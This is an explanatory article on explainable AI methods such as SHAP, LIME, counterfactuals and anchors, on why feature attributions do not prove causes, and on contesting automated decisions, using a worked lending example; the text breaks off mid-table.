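# Explanations of automated decisions: their use in contesting and debugging, and why they do not prove causes

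## What explanations of automated decisions are and who uses them

An automated decision is one based wholly or partly on the output of a computer model. Banks use such models to decide whether to grant loans, hospitals use them to flag patients at risk, and employers use them to screen job applications. An explanation is any account of why the model produced its output. The research field that develops these explanations is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI.

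Explanations of automated decisions are older than today's machine learning. Expert systems, which date from the 1970s and consist of hand-written if-then rules, could display the conditions of the rule they had just applied. Models that learn from data lost this property. A large neural network contains millions of numbers that depend on one another, and nobody can work out the reason for a particular decision by reading them. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers published four methods that are still often discussed in the literature: LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and anchors. Much of the discussion around them concerned the people affected by decisions, partly because European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. But *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), which drew on interviews with organisations, found that the main users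 of explanations were engineers and data scientists who audited models before release.

A small example shows how the methods work. A lender knows only whether each applicant has a late phone bill on file. Practitioners call this input a feature. The lender's model predicts a 35% risk of default with a late bill and 7.4% without. About 24 in every 100 applicants have a late bill, so the average prediction is 14%. The lender refuses anyone above 20%. An applicant with a late bill applies, and the lender refuses.

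### The kinds of explanation

Feature attribution, the most familiar kind of explanation, gives each feature a score for its share of the output. For the refused applicant, the explanation would be one line, "late phone bill, +21 points". That score is the applicant's prediction (35) minus the average (14). Someone without a late bill would get a score of -6.6.

When a model uses several features, each feature's share of a prediction depends on the order in which they are added. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, averages each share over every possible order. Suppose a second lender also records low income. Its model's average prediction is again 14%, and its prediction for an applicant with both a late bill and a low income is 40%. The average is 30% among all applicants with a late bill and 20% among all those with a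 low income. If the bill is added first, it accounts for 16 points (30 - 14) and income for the remaining 10. If income is added first, it accounts for 6 points (20 - 14) and the bill for the remaining 20. The averages are 18 points for the bill and 8 for income, which add up to the 26 points between 14% and 40%.

In general, the prediction equals a base value (the average prediction) plus one score per feature: f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one set of scores of this form meets three conditions: the scores add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. These scores are called Shapley values, after a 1953 result in game theory on how to divide a joint gain among players. The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature and exceeds eight million at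 23 features, so software often approximates the scores.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), gets its scores by running the model on many altered copies of a case (for a text, copies with some words missing). It then fits a simple linear formula to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original, and the formula's coefficients are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the real model f in the neighbourhood π of the case, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as counting for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it.

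Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) point out in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that different attribution methods give very different scores for the same prediction, so they cannot all be measuring the same "importance". Sarpong and Commey (2026), who survey the methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of the disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference point for the comparison. Even the one-feature lender has to choose a reference point. The late bill scores +21 against the average applicant and +27.6 against an applicant without a late bill, and both scores are correct.

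A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the form and gives the example of a lender that turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them at £45,000. To find such a change, software searches for inputs close to the real ones that produce a different output. The software has to run the model but doesn't need to examine its internals, which suits companies that want to protect trade secrets.

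Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a hypothetical job applicant who was rejected but would have been hired if he had had one more year of experience, and would also have been hired if he had been white. Software that reports only the smallest change may well report the year of experience and leave out race.

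A rule-based explanation gives conditions that are enough to determine the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, call such a rule an anchor. One of their examples, for a model of loans on the Lending Club website, is that a FICO score (the main American credit score) of 649 or lower leads to a prediction of "bad loan". The algorithm starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, testing each candidate on altered versions of the case. It stops when the output very probably stays the same in at least 95% of them. That percentage is the rule's precision, and its coverage is the share of all cases to which it applies. For the one-feature lender, the anchor is "if there is a late bill on file, refuse", with a precision of 100% and a coverage of 24%. Bordt and colleagues count anchors and counterfactuals among the methods with a clear meaning, because a reader can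 tell which questions they do and do not answer.

Other explanations point to cases instead of features, such as "Of the five past applicants most like you, two defaulted." The survey *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes several ways to choose the cases. A model can learn a small set of typical examples and compare each new case with them. Software can look up a case's nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. It can also compute influence functions, which link a prediction to the training examples that most affected it. Influence methods rank the entire training set, which is too large for anyone to read, so *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) compares ways to select 1 to 25 examples from the ranking.

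The methods described so far are mostly post hoc, meaning that they explain a finished model that is not itself readable. A transparent model, such as the lender's, is simple enough for a person to follow directly, so the model is its own explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a complete model of re-arrest within two years that has only three rules. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences; it predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary score widely used in American courts that takes in more than 130 factors. Rudin concludes that opaque models usually have no advantage in high-stakes settings. This is persuasive for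 tables of meaningful features, such as credit files, but much less so for text and images, where Ribeiro and colleagues hold that almost no readable rule-based system is suitable.

Language models can also give reasons for a decision in ordinary prose. A lender that used one to screen a loan application might receive the output "Refuse, because a late phone bill suggests trouble in keeping up with payments." *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes free-text rationales for an answer from chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text that a model generates before its answer. The model generates both in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe how it reached the answer.

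### Faithfulness and the Rashomon set

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They worry that a judge could read a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a defendant's risk score and believe it describes how the model produced the score.

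An explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using this tool would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany right answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked. A test of faithfulness therefore has to involve the model itself. One such test is to remove the words that an explanation marks as important and check whether the model's output changes.

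An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model computes them. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the American data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce the predictions quite well. An explanation based on the second model could be "This person will be arrested because they are black," even though the first model does not use race. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation short of the model itself to be perfectly faithful, and propose measuring faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs.

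Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes just one model, and a lender usually had many to choose from. The Rashomon set is the set of models that fit the data about equally well. It takes its name from Kurosawa's film, in which four views of the same murder yield no single truth. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained seven types of model on a FICO credit data set with 23 features. The test accuracies all fell between 70% and 74%. The researchers then scrambled single features in four of the better models and recorded how much the prediction error grew:

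| Model | External risk estimate scrambled | Share of credit limit in use scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | +18% | +3% |
| Logistic regression | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | +1% | 0% |

The additive model, the most accurate of the seven, relied most on a third feature, the number of recent credit inquiries. So which feature mattered most depends on the model, although a lender could have defended any of the seven on accuracy. The models also sometimes disagree about whether a particular person will default, so whether that person is refused credit depends on which model the developers happened to keep. This disagreement is known as predictive multiplicity (*Systemizing Multiplicity*, 2025).

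### Who uses explanations, and for what

Papers list different users of explanations depending on the paper's purpose. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) names developers, business owners, decision-makers and the groups a system affects. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), which starts from legal requirements, includes workers' and consumers' organisations that act for affected people. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) includes regulators and auditors, who may require documents showing compliance.

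The decision subject, the person a lender or employer makes a decision about, may want contestation or recourse. Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong or improper. Recourse means the steps a person can take to get a better decision next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish the two by their starting assumption. Someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision as valid, while someone who contests it presumes that it may be mistaken. For example, an applicant refused a loan because of a late bill could seek recourse by paying future bills on time and reapplying, or contest the refusal by objecting that the bill was never late.

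Recourse and contestation require different information. Huang and Grote observe that people seeking recourse need to know about features they can change, while a charge of discrimination concerns features they cannot change, such as race or age. Contestation is also adversarial, so a lender has little reason to disclose a counterfactual that would undermine its decision.

| User | What they do | What the explanation must be true of |
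|---|---|---|
| Decision subject (contestation) | Challenge a past decision | The model that produced the decision, the data on file, and the person's real circumstances |
| Decision subject (recourse) | Change something and apply again | The model in force at the next application, and the effect of the person's actions on its inputs |
| Developer | Find and repair faults | The model, over many cases, including unusual ones |
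| Decision-maker | Accept or override an output | The model's handling of this case, in a form that the decision-maker can check against other knowledge of it |
| Auditor or regulator | Check compliance with law and standards | The model in actual use, across everyone it scores |
| Researcher | Form hypotheses for later tests | The data, and ultimately the world |

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between two versions of SHAP should depend on the application. The versions differ in how they treat features whose values are unknown. Suppose the lender's file also shows late electricity bills, which the model ignores but which often go with late phone bills. One version fills in the unknown phone bill without regard to the electricity bill, and gives the electricity bill a score of zero. The other fills it in with what is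 typical for people who pay their electricity late. Those people more often have late phone bills, so the electricity bill gets a positive score. A refused applicant needs the score of zero, because the model never used the electricity bill. A researcher looking for patterns in the data may prefer the positive score. Chen and colleagues use credit risk as their example of when to be true to the model, and biological discovery as their example of when to be true to the data.

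### Three questions

People use the same explanation to try to answer three different questions: what the model computed, whether the decision was right, and what would change the outcome in the world. The +21 points show only what the model computed. Both they and the counterfactual that the applicant would have got the loan with no late bill on file support a model-level claim, which is a claim about how the output depends on the inputs. Anyone with access to the model can check either by running it.

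Whether the refusal was right depends on facts outside the model. Freiesleben and colleagues measure the actual decision against two standards. It is normatively correct if it fits what the lender cares about, which is whether this applicant would have repaid. Nobody knows that in advance, so the lender sets a threshold and accepts some mistakes. The decision is epistemically correct if it follows from that threshold and the true probability of default, given the applicant's true features. The actual decision uses an estimated probability and recorded features, and either can be wrong.

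Suppose the phone company reported the late bill in error. The risk should then have been 7.4% by the lender's own figures, which is below its 20% limit, so the refusal was epistemically incorrect. The attribution would still be +21, because the model used the erroneous record, but the applicant could at least have used it to see which record to check. Even if the record is correct, the refusal may still be a mistake. If the 35% is accurate, 65 of every 100 applicants with a late bill would repay their loans, and the lender refuses all 100. Refusing those 65 is a mistake when judged by what they would have done, and the lender accepted such mistakes when it set its limit at 20%.

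The question about the world calls for a world-level claim, which says what would happen to the real outcome if somebody changed something. Researchers write such a change with the operator do(). The 7.4% is the risk among people whose bills happened to be on time, while P(default | do(bill on time)) is the risk if someone stepped in and made sure that the bill was paid on time. The two may differ. Sarpong and Commey say that confusing attributions with causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses. When Wachter and colleagues introduced counterfactual explanations, they acknowledged that these explanations describe what a system "believes", which may not match reality, and require no knowledge of causes.

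The word "outcome" can mislead here because it may refer to the loan decision or to the default. If the late bill is removed from the file, the model's estimate falls to 7.4% and the lender approves the loan. Whether removing it also makes the applicant more likely to repay depends on why people with late bills default, and the lender's figures do not include that information.

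## Theory: why an explanation of a model does not establish a cause

Suppose people with late phone bills default more often because of hardship the lender cannot see, such as illness or a lost job. One applicant in five is in hardship, which raises the chance of a late bill from 10% to 80% and the chance of default from 5% to 50%. Hardship is then a confounder, a common cause that makes late bills and default vary together although neither affects the other.

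Among 1,000 applicants, the numbers work out as follows:

| | In hardship | Not in hardship | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late bill | 160 | 80 | 80 + 4 = 84 | 84 / 240 = 35% |
| Bill on time | 40 | 720 | 20 + 36 = 56 | 56 / 760 = 7.4% |
| Everyone | 200 | 800 | 100 + 40 = 140 | 14% |

These are exactly the lender's figures, so its model is as accurate as a model using only this feature can be. A late bill predicts default because it is a sign of hardship. Two thirds of the applicants with late bills are in hardship, compared with about 5% of the others.

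Now suppose a fault at the phone company makes every applicant's bill late. There are still 200 people in hardship, of whom 100 default, and 40 of the other 800 default too. The rate is 14%. If instead somebody steps in and pays every bill on time, the same 140 people default. The two calculations differ only in how they weight hardship (h):

P(default | late) = Σ P(default | h) × P(h | late) = 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.05 × 1/3 = 35%

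P(default | do(late)) = Σ P(default | h) × P(h) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 14%

P(default | do(on time)) is also 14%, so the late bill has no causal effect on default, even though the attribution of +21 points is exact.

### The Shapley formula and the choice it hides

With only one feature there is nothing to approximate, and the +21 is a true Shapley value. The general formula for the score of feature j is

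φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features other than j, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in the prediction when j becomes known as well. The fraction is a weight. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, explain it as a probability: if someone shuffles the features at random, it is the chance that the features ahead of j are exactly those in S. With two features, both weights are ½, so the second lender's late bill gets ½(30 − 14) + ½(40 − 20), the same 18 points as before.

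The two versions of SHAP that Chen and colleagues compared define v(S) differently. If only the bill is known, the software has to fill in the income. The conditional version averages over the incomes of applicants who have a late bill: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The interventional version sets the bill to late and draws incomes from all applicants: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

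A small example in Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how far apart they can be. Two yes-or-no features always have the same value, and the model uses only the first. In the lender's terms, every applicant's phone and electricity bills are either both late or both on time, and the model reads only the phone bill. For an applicant with late bills:

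| Version | v(nothing) | v(phone) | v(electricity) | v(both) | Phone score | Electricity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 14 | 35 | 35 | 35 | +10.5 | +10.5 |
| Interventional | 14 | 35 | 14 | 35 | +21 | 0 |

The conditional score measures how much a feature reveals about the prediction, whether or not the model uses that feature. The interventional score measures how the output responds when the software changes the input. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditional averages, but these are hard to compute, so their software approximated them with interventional averages. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional averages were the right definition, and that later attempts to "improve" the approximation were a mistake.

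Their argument is itself causal, but the only causal knowledge it requires is that a program's inputs cause its output. They separate a person's real features from the values the software feeds into the model. Changing an input to "late" does not affect the applicant's actual bill or income, so the other inputs keep their ordinary distribution, and the result is the interventional average.

Those who call attributions causal are right about the software. If the lender changes the entry it feeds into its model from "on time" to "late", the output rises, whatever the state of the applicant's finances. The lender can establish this by experiment in a few seconds. But the +21 comes from intervening on an entry in a file, while the zero comes from intervening on the actual bill. Janzing and colleagues say they make no claim about causes outside the computer, where the outcome may even cause the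 features.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22" in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Conditional scores depend on which columns are in the file. Suppose a second credit bureau reports the same late bills to the second lender, so that the file holds the bill twice but every prediction stays the same. The bill's score drops from 18 to 8.7, its copy also gets 8.7, and income rises from 8 to 8.7, so income now ties with the bill instead of scoring less than half as much. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could differ for this reason if one included a harmless-looking feature that duplicates a sensitive one.

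Interventional scores avoid this problem but require running the model on applicants who could not exist. If a file contains income, debt and the ratio of debt to income, changing one at a time produces applicants with no debt and a ratio of 40%. The model was not trained on such cases, so its output for them is arbitrary, yet it still enters the score. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanations look fair.

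Neither version measures effects in the world outside the model. With a single feature, both give +21, even though the causal effect of the bill is zero.

### Four ways for prediction and cause to part

Hidden hardship is a confounder. A feature can also predict an outcome because the outcome causes it. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) describe a hospital that uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid, so that it can keep them out. Symptoms predict infection well, so they should get a high score. But a visitor who takes cough drops lowers the model's estimate while remaining just as infectious.

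The opposite error occurs when a real cause gets a score of zero. This can happen when the cause acts through another variable, called a mediator. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of bicycle rentals, where the season affects the temperature and the temperature affects how many people rent. If a model relies on temperature alone, the season's interventional score is zero, even though the season causes much of the variation in rentals.

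The fourth arrangement involves a collider, which is a common effect of two variables. It can give a feature a negative score even if the feature has no beneficial effect.

In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that, under four conditions, changing an input alters a model's average prediction if and only if that feature is a direct cause of the outcome in the world. The data must show all the dependencies that the causal structure implies, and no others. The model must reproduce the true probabilities exactly. No relevant variable may be missing, and no feature may be a consequence of the outcome. The lender's model does not meet these conditions because hardship is missing from its file, and the Covid model does not because symptoms follow from infection. The bicycle model can meet them, but changing the season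 still leaves its average prediction the same, because the season is an indirect cause.

Cheng and colleagues then relax the requirement that nothing be missing by accepting a "proxy", a visible effect of a hidden direct cause, in place of that cause. The late bill is such a proxy for hardship. Accepting proxies is reasonable if a banker wants to check that the model has picked up something real about borrowers, but it doesn't help in deciding what to change, because paying the bill doesn't relieve the hardship.

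### A misleading negative score

Martin and Haufe's main example is a blood test for diabetes. The patient has ignored the doctor's request to skip breakfast, and the model knows both the patient's blood glucose and the carbohydrates in the breakfast. In the simulated population, 15% of people have diabetes, carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

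where diabetes is 1 or 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated. Both raise glucose, which makes glucose the collider.

Take a patient with a glucose of 140 after a large breakfast of 100. From the glucose alone, the probability of diabetes is 61%. But people without diabetes average 125 after such a breakfast and people with diabetes average 165, so 140 is fairly ordinary for a healthy person. Once the breakfast is known too, the probability falls to 2%. The Shapley values follow from the formula:

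- Glucose: ½(61 − 15) + ½(2 − 15), or about +17 points
- Carbohydrates: ½(15 − 15) + ½(2 − 61), or about −30 points

The scores correctly add up to the fall from 15% to 2%. The model is right to lower its estimate, as a good doctor would, because the breakfast explains the high glucose. But a reader could easily and wrongly conclude from the −30 that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

Martin and Haufe's remedy, the cc-Shapley value (for "causal context"), changes how the formula treats the other features. Instead of observing the features in S, it supposes that someone has set them:

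E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Here Y is the real outcome, diabetes. If someone set the patient's glucose to 140 by other means, the reading would carry no information about breakfast or diabetes, and breakfast would no longer be an alternative explanation for it. The score for carbohydrates would become zero. The score for glucose would stay at +17, because nothing affects breakfast in this example, so setting breakfast is equivalent to observing it.

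However, the scores no longer add up to the change in the model's estimate. This patient's estimate has fallen by 13 points, but the only score left is +17. Martin and Haufe accept this because treating the features unequally removes the false association. The ordinary scores are more useful to a patient who asks why the estimate is only 2%, because the breakfast is why the model's estimate is low.

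Their second example is more worrying because the feature is a real cause. A high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes in the simulated population, yet it gets negative Shapley values, as if it lowered the risk, once the model also has glucose and average blood sugar, both of which BMI and diabetes affect. The cc-Shapley values have the right sign. Martin and Haufe also tried the method on real measurements of eight proteins. High levels of one protein, P38, often got negative ordinary Shapley values for predicting another, while the cc-Shapley values were closer to the association between the two proteins considered alone.

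Scoring every feature on its own might be a simpler way to avoid colliders, but it can miss features that matter only in combination. If an outcome occurs when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin predicts the outcome by itself, but the two together determine it.

### Recourse: changing the score or changing the outcome

Suppose the refused applicant acts on the lender's counterfactual explanation, sets up automatic payments and applies again. The lender approves the loan, but the applicant is as likely to default as before. Among people who would otherwise have had late bills, two in three are in hardship, and 35% will default whether or not their bills are paid on time. If everyone with a late bill did the same, the lender would expect 7.4% of its borrowers to default, but the actual rate would be 14%, the average over all applicants calculated earlier.

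König and colleagues distinguish acceptance, a change in the decision, from improvement, a change in the outcome. They argue that recourse should aim at improvement, for the applicant's sake as well as the lender's. If a lender promises to accept applicants who make a change that does not reduce their risk, it commits itself to making mistakes. If it makes no promise, it may retrain its model, and the applicant's effort is wasted. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) writes the distinction as two equations. An action a changes the features to x′ = x + Gₓᵀa and the outcome to y′ = y + G_yᵀa, where the matrices Gₓ and G_y hold the effects of each action. Automatic payment changes the features but not the outcome, so it has a nonzero entry in Gₓ and a zero in G_y.

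König and colleagues propose a method that looks for the easiest action that makes a good outcome probable enough, considering only actions on causes of the outcome. It has two versions. If the equations that connect the variables are known, it estimates P(Y = 1 | do(a), x), the chance of a good outcome for this person. If only the causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which) is known, it estimates the chance for people who match the person on everything the action does not affect. For a visitor considering vaccination, the second version could use the visitor's postcode but not the symptoms. It also requires that there are no hidden confounders, so the lender could not apply it to its own file.

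One could instead change the model to stop relying on features that people can game. König and colleagues reply that such features are often highly predictive. Without the late bill, the lender would have to give everyone the same 14%.

Counterfactual explanations also ignore how features affect one another. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a bank that approves a loan when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. Counterfactual explanations could correctly state that a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000 would be enough. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is $225,000. The $25,000 raise in the first counterfactual is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary.

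The advice can also fail outright. In another of their examples, a counterfactual recommends moving a rice paddy uphill to increase the yield, but higher ground is colder, so the yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing just the features named in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if those features affect no other feature in the model. Their alternative method searches for actions instead of target feature values, and calculates how each action affects all the features. It still aims at acceptance, a limitation that König and colleagues try to address.

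### What attributions can fail to show even about the model

So far the scores have described the model correctly. But people often also use them to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and this can fail even as a claim about the model. Kumar and colleagues give the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a score of +2. That person might well try to increase x further, but 2 is the maximum, so any change in x would lower the output.

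*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over a set of reference cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

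Suppose a user sees only the scores and has to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near a case, such as rising with income or falling with income. Sensitivity and specificity are the user's guaranteed rates of correct answers when the model behaves in the one way or the other. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin. It rests on two assumptions:

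1. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and some of the baseline lies outside the range that the user is asking about.
2. The model could have any behaviour inside that range, combined with a function made of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

The proof relies on completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. This requirement makes the scores depend on how the model behaves far from the case. One can therefore keep the model the same near the case and change it elsewhere until a score takes any chosen value, so a model whose output rises with a feature near the case can get the same score for that feature as a model whose output falls.

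This worst-case result depends on its assumptions. It does not apply to linear models or to the lender's late bill, which is either on file or not. A positive score for the late bill does mean that it raises the output. But the problem also arises outside contrived networks. For a family of simple curves with one input, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They also found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all their tests on eight standard data sets. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring whole groups of features instead.

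Mistakes of this kind can affect patients. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that wrongly inferred from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. To find out whether a model responds to a feature, they recommend running it on many altered inputs. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether any of ten features matters. This method works for questions about the model itself. Even after a million runs of its own model, the lender would learn only that a late bill moves the output from 7.4% to 35%.

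### Causal Shapley values and their relatives

Several researchers have tried to make the scores account for causes. Heskes and colleagues define causal Shapley values by v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The intervention now takes place in the world, so changing one feature also changes the features it affects.

Suppose a model predicts 10 extra bicycle rentals for each degree above the yearly average of 12°C, and the temperature reaches 13°C on a winter day, when 4°C is normal. The model then predicts 10 rentals above average. The interventional scores are 0 for the season and +10 for the temperature, the same as for any other day at 13°C. The causal Shapley values are −40 for the season and +50 for the temperature, because winter normally lowers the temperature and this day is unusually warm for winter. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed, always add causes before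 their effects, so they give the season the full −80 and the temperature +90.

Not all of these methods answer the question about the world. Martin and Haufe compared several on the diabetes example, and the same formulas can be applied to the lender:

| Version | Late bill | Large breakfast | High glucose | Causal knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley | +21 | Negative | Positive | None |
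| Causal Shapley | +21 | Negative | Positive | Graph of the features, or part of it |
| Asymmetric Shapley, as adapted by Martin and Haufe | +21 | Zero | Positive | Causal order of the features, or part of it |
| cc-Shapley | +21 | Zero | Positive | Graph of the features and the outcome |
| do-Shapley | 0 | Zero | Zero | Graph of the features and the outcome, including common causes |

Causal Shapley values leave the late bill at +21 because they explain the model's output, and actually paying a bill late does raise that output. The cc-Shapley value explains the real outcome, but the feature being scored keeps its non-causal associations, so this method removes the distortion from colliders but not from confounders. Only do-Shapley values, from Jung and colleagues, are calculated by setting every feature and measuring the effect on the real outcome, and only they give the bill its correct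 causal effect of zero. They also give glucose zero, correctly, since lowering a patient's glucose would not remove the diabetes, but this makes them useless to a doctor deciding which measurement to rely on for a diagnosis.

### Where the causal graph has to come from

All the causal versions need information that is not in the model. Heskes and colleagues show this with four causal structures for the same two features. In one the first feature affects the second, in another the second affects the first, in a third they share a hidden cause, and in the last they affect each other. All four produce identical data, but the right causal scores are different for each.

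*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to learn the graph from the data. It uses the PC algorithm, which starts by connecting every pair of variables and removes a connection whenever a statistical test indicates that the two are independent, given some of the others. The algorithm then works out the direction of as many of the remaining connections as it can. Often several graphs remain possible, and a second algorithm estimates the effects under each. This can narrow down the possibilities when there are many variables. But the PC algorithm requires the data to include every common cause, and the lender cannot assume that they do.

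The lender's case shows why no algorithm can establish a cause from the file and the model alone. In an imagined second world without hidden hardship, 24% of people have a late bill by chance, and the bill itself causes defaults, perhaps because the phone company cuts off people who need a phone for work. Of those with late bills, 35% default, compared with 7.4% of the others. The lender's file would look the same in both worlds, but paying the bill does nothing to the risk of default in the first and cuts it by almost four fifths in the second. Any algorithm that uses only the file and the model must give the same answer in both, so it must be wrong in at least one.

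A randomised trial would distinguish the two worlds. The lender could pay the phone bills of a random half of its applicants on time, lend to everyone and see who defaults. In either world, 14% of the applicants who got no help would default. Among those who got help, the rate would still be 14% if hardship causes default, but would fall to 7.4% if late phone bills do. Choosing applicants at random makes hardship equally common in both halves. The trial would be expensive, since the lender would have to lend to people it would normally refuse.

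The alternative is an identification argument, which is a case for calculating the effect of an intervention from data that nobody randomised. If the lender recorded hardship, it could compare people with and without late bills separately among those in hardship and those not, and then average the results:

P(default | do(late)) = Σ P(default | late, h) × P(h)

The lender would find default rates of 50% and 5% whether or not the bill was late, so the estimated effect of a late bill would be zero. The formula is valid only if it leaves out no other common cause of late bills and defaults. The lender would have to defend that assumption from what it knows about how people fall behind on their payments, because nothing in the file can confirm it.

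## Theory: what an explanation can prove when a decision is challenged

An applicant who wants a lender to reverse a refusal has to show that the refusal was a mistake. Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations can help. A company may hold tens of thousands of records about a person, and someone who doesn't know which ones mattered has to check them all. A counterfactual about income directs the applicant to one record. If the lender has the wrong income on file, the applicant has grounds for a challenge.

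Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, object that this is the paper's only example of a challenge, and that it concerns wrong data. A model can also draw a bad conclusion from correct data. An explanation describes what the model does, and people have to compare it with what they already know to notice the mistake. For example, a hospital model linked asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can tell that something is wrong. Patients with asthma had survived more often because they went to hospital earlier and got more intensive treatment.

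Intuition helps less with patterns that are merely strange. If the model had linked pneumonia deaths to skin cancer, even a doctor might not know whether to object. Employees who install a web browser that didn't come with their computer apparently stay longer in their jobs, which may be a coincidence or reflect something real about them. Machine learning is most valuable when it finds patterns nobody would have guessed, so a rule against strange patterns would exclude some of the most useful ones.

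People are also quick to believe a good story. Selbst and Barocas discuss a well-known model that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photographs. While writing, they found that they disagreed about which animal appeared with snow. They suspect that they would have found the story just as convincing with the animals swapped.

### What a clash with intuition proves

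Freiesleben and colleagues ask what an applicant can prove if the intuition is correct. They use the two standards for a correct decision described earlier, written in symbols. Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and p(x) is the true probability of repayment for someone with features x. The lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 20%, so its threshold τ for the probability of repayment is 80%.

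- The normatively correct decision is to approve if Y = 1.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve if p(x) > τ.
- The actual decision is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is what the file says about the applicant.

A challenge can then succeed at four levels, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What the applicant shows | Evidence |
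|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about whether this applicant would repay | Relevant facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true features call for a different decision | Wrong records, or disagreement among equally good models |
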